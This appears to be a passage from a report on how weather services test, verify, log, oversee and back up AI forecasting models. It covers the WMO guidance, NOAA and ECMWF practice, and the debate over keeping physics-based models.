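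Running a new version for four weeks can reveal a wrong file format or a bias in everyday temperatures. But those weeks have less than a 0.1% chance of including a particular town's 100-year flood, and a trial in spring misses the Atlantic hurricane season. A service should therefore also run the new version on past disasters, preferably ones that its developers left out of the training data. If the service also changes its alert thresholds, it needs to rerun those disasters with the new thresholds.

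In Malawi, a WMO pilot project lets forecasters run Bris, the Norwegian regional AI model, and compare its forecasts with their existing ones. According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, the forecasters are assessing its accuracy and its usefulness for early warnings. This local assessment is more informative for Malawi than ECMWF's global scores.

Public scores also help users judge an agency's own claims. FOX Weather's *NOAA launches 3 new AI-driven global forecasting models* reports that NOAA's AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physics-based ensemble, while insideHPC's account describes their skill as comparable. NOAA added its AI models to its verification websites on 17 June 2026 (National Weather Service, *Service Change Notice 26-60*, 2026), six months after it put them into operation.

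Dueben and colleagues list what a forecasting centre needs for continuous operation, including monitoring, audit trails, reproducible results and fallback options. A useful fallback plan for a warning service specifies who switches to the physics-based forecast, when they switch and which alert threshold then applies. The AI model's threshold may not suit the physics-based model, since the two can have different biases.

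After a missed flood, investigators need to find out which part of the system failed. The service should therefore keep the starting state, model version, forecast probabilities, alert threshold, and any decision to override the model and the reason for it. For an AI ensemble, it should also keep the random noise or the forecasts themselves, because a rerun may otherwise give a different result. ECMWF publishes reviews of severe events and invites comments from users on its *Forecast User Portal*, where smaller services can compare their experience with others'.

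### How forecasters use AI guidance

The US National Hurricane Center began researching AI models in 2022 and started using them operationally in 2025, according to a NOAA presentation. The center's forecasts of Hurricane Melissa's strength suggest that human forecasters can still add something, although they had seen the AI guidance first.

There is much less evidence about what forecasters do when an AI forecast looks wrong. In November 2025, ECMWF held webinars on the basics, known faults and accuracy of its AI models. In the slides for one of them, *An AIFS guide for operational forecasters* (2025), ECMWF asked participants to describe how they use the output because it wanted to understand this better. It is more important to know how often forecasters are right when they overrule the model, which a service could measure by logging overrides.

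Forecasters can also lose the skill they need to overrule the AI system. Dueben and colleagues warn that expert knowledge may erode as AI agents take over scientific and operational work. They suggest that staff regularly practice diagnosing forecasts and run tests to look for ways the system can fail. A warning service could replay a past disaster with an AI forecast that looks realistic but is much too weak, and see whether anyone notices.

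If an alert goes out only when the AI model's forecast crosses a threshold, a forecaster who sees a record flood in the physics-based ensemble may lack the authority to act on it. The service can let the duty forecaster issue an alert on that evidence and explain the decision afterwards. This will cause some false alarms, and the service can use the log to judge whether they were worth accepting. The alert may still reach people too late, as the delayed phone alert in Valencia shows.

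### International guidance and legal duties

In its guidance, WMO asks services to verify AI products rigorously before using them in operations. Human experts remain responsible for judging the output and turning it into action, and national weather services remain the authoritative source of public warnings. WMO also acknowledges that AI models may do worse in rare events and in places with few observations. In October 2025, the World Meteorological Congress adopted a call on AI stating that AI must complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them.

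Common standards for testing AI forecasts are still being prepared. After a workshop of more than 200 experts in October 2025, the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project drew up a plan to test AI and physics-based models in the same way, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). The tests include extremes, physical consistency and regions that global studies often neglect, and the project aims to avoid using the same data for training and testing. In June 2026, WMO's *Ver-AI Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts* still described the in-depth assessment of AI forecasts as "very incomplete". The summary of the 32 resolutions and decisions from WMO's Executive Council meeting that month lists none specifically on AI.

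The guidance and the call are not laws. National law and any contract with the model's supplier determine who may issue a public warning and who is liable if it fails. A service should settle both questions before it sends automatic alerts, particularly if the supplier describes its forecasts as informational only, as Google does.

### Can weather services cut back physics-based models?

NOAA's AI ensemble needs only 9% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart uses. Dueben and colleagues argue that new supercomputers will not automatically give physics-based models more usable computing power for the same money, because gains in chip performance per dollar and per watt are ending, and the costs of energy and of moving data are rising steeply. They also argue that depending on physics-based systems ties AI models to slower, incremental progress. These are good reasons for a weather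 service to ask whether it needs to run as many physics-based forecasts as before.

Beucler and colleagues reply that weather services still need physics-based modelling, although AI changes where they need it. If the physics-based systems deteriorate, so will the training data, starting states and benchmarks that AI models depend on. In the press release for the launch, Florian Pappenberger, ECMWF's director-general, presented the physics-based and AI upgrades as joint advances.

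The strongest challenge to this view comes from AI systems that forecast directly from observations. Dueben and colleagues consider it an open question whether observations alone contain enough information for these systems to compete with current methods. If so, access to observations will become the main constraint. Beucler and colleagues point out that even these systems use observational products with physical modelling built in, such as measurements processed from satellite signals.

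The dispute is easier to judge one task at a time. Physics-based models help produce the analysis every few hours, reconstruct past weather for training, and forecast the next two weeks. Cutting the analysis or the reconstructions would harm the AI models. Cutting some of the two-week forecasts would not harm them directly, and users might notice little difference on ordinary days. But those forecasts are the best check on AI models that share blind spots with one another, and the backup if an AI model fails.

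Many countries have never run a global model and depend on a few large centres. For them, an AI model may be an improvement even if it has gaps, provided that someone else keeps producing good starting states. The risk is that several large centres cut back their physics-based systems at the same time, each relying on the others to maintain theirs. Before switching off a physics-based system, a centre could withhold that system's forecasts from some of its forecasters for a season and compare the warnings they would have issued with the official ones. It would also need to repeat the comparison on past record-breaking events, because a single season may not include any relevant ones.
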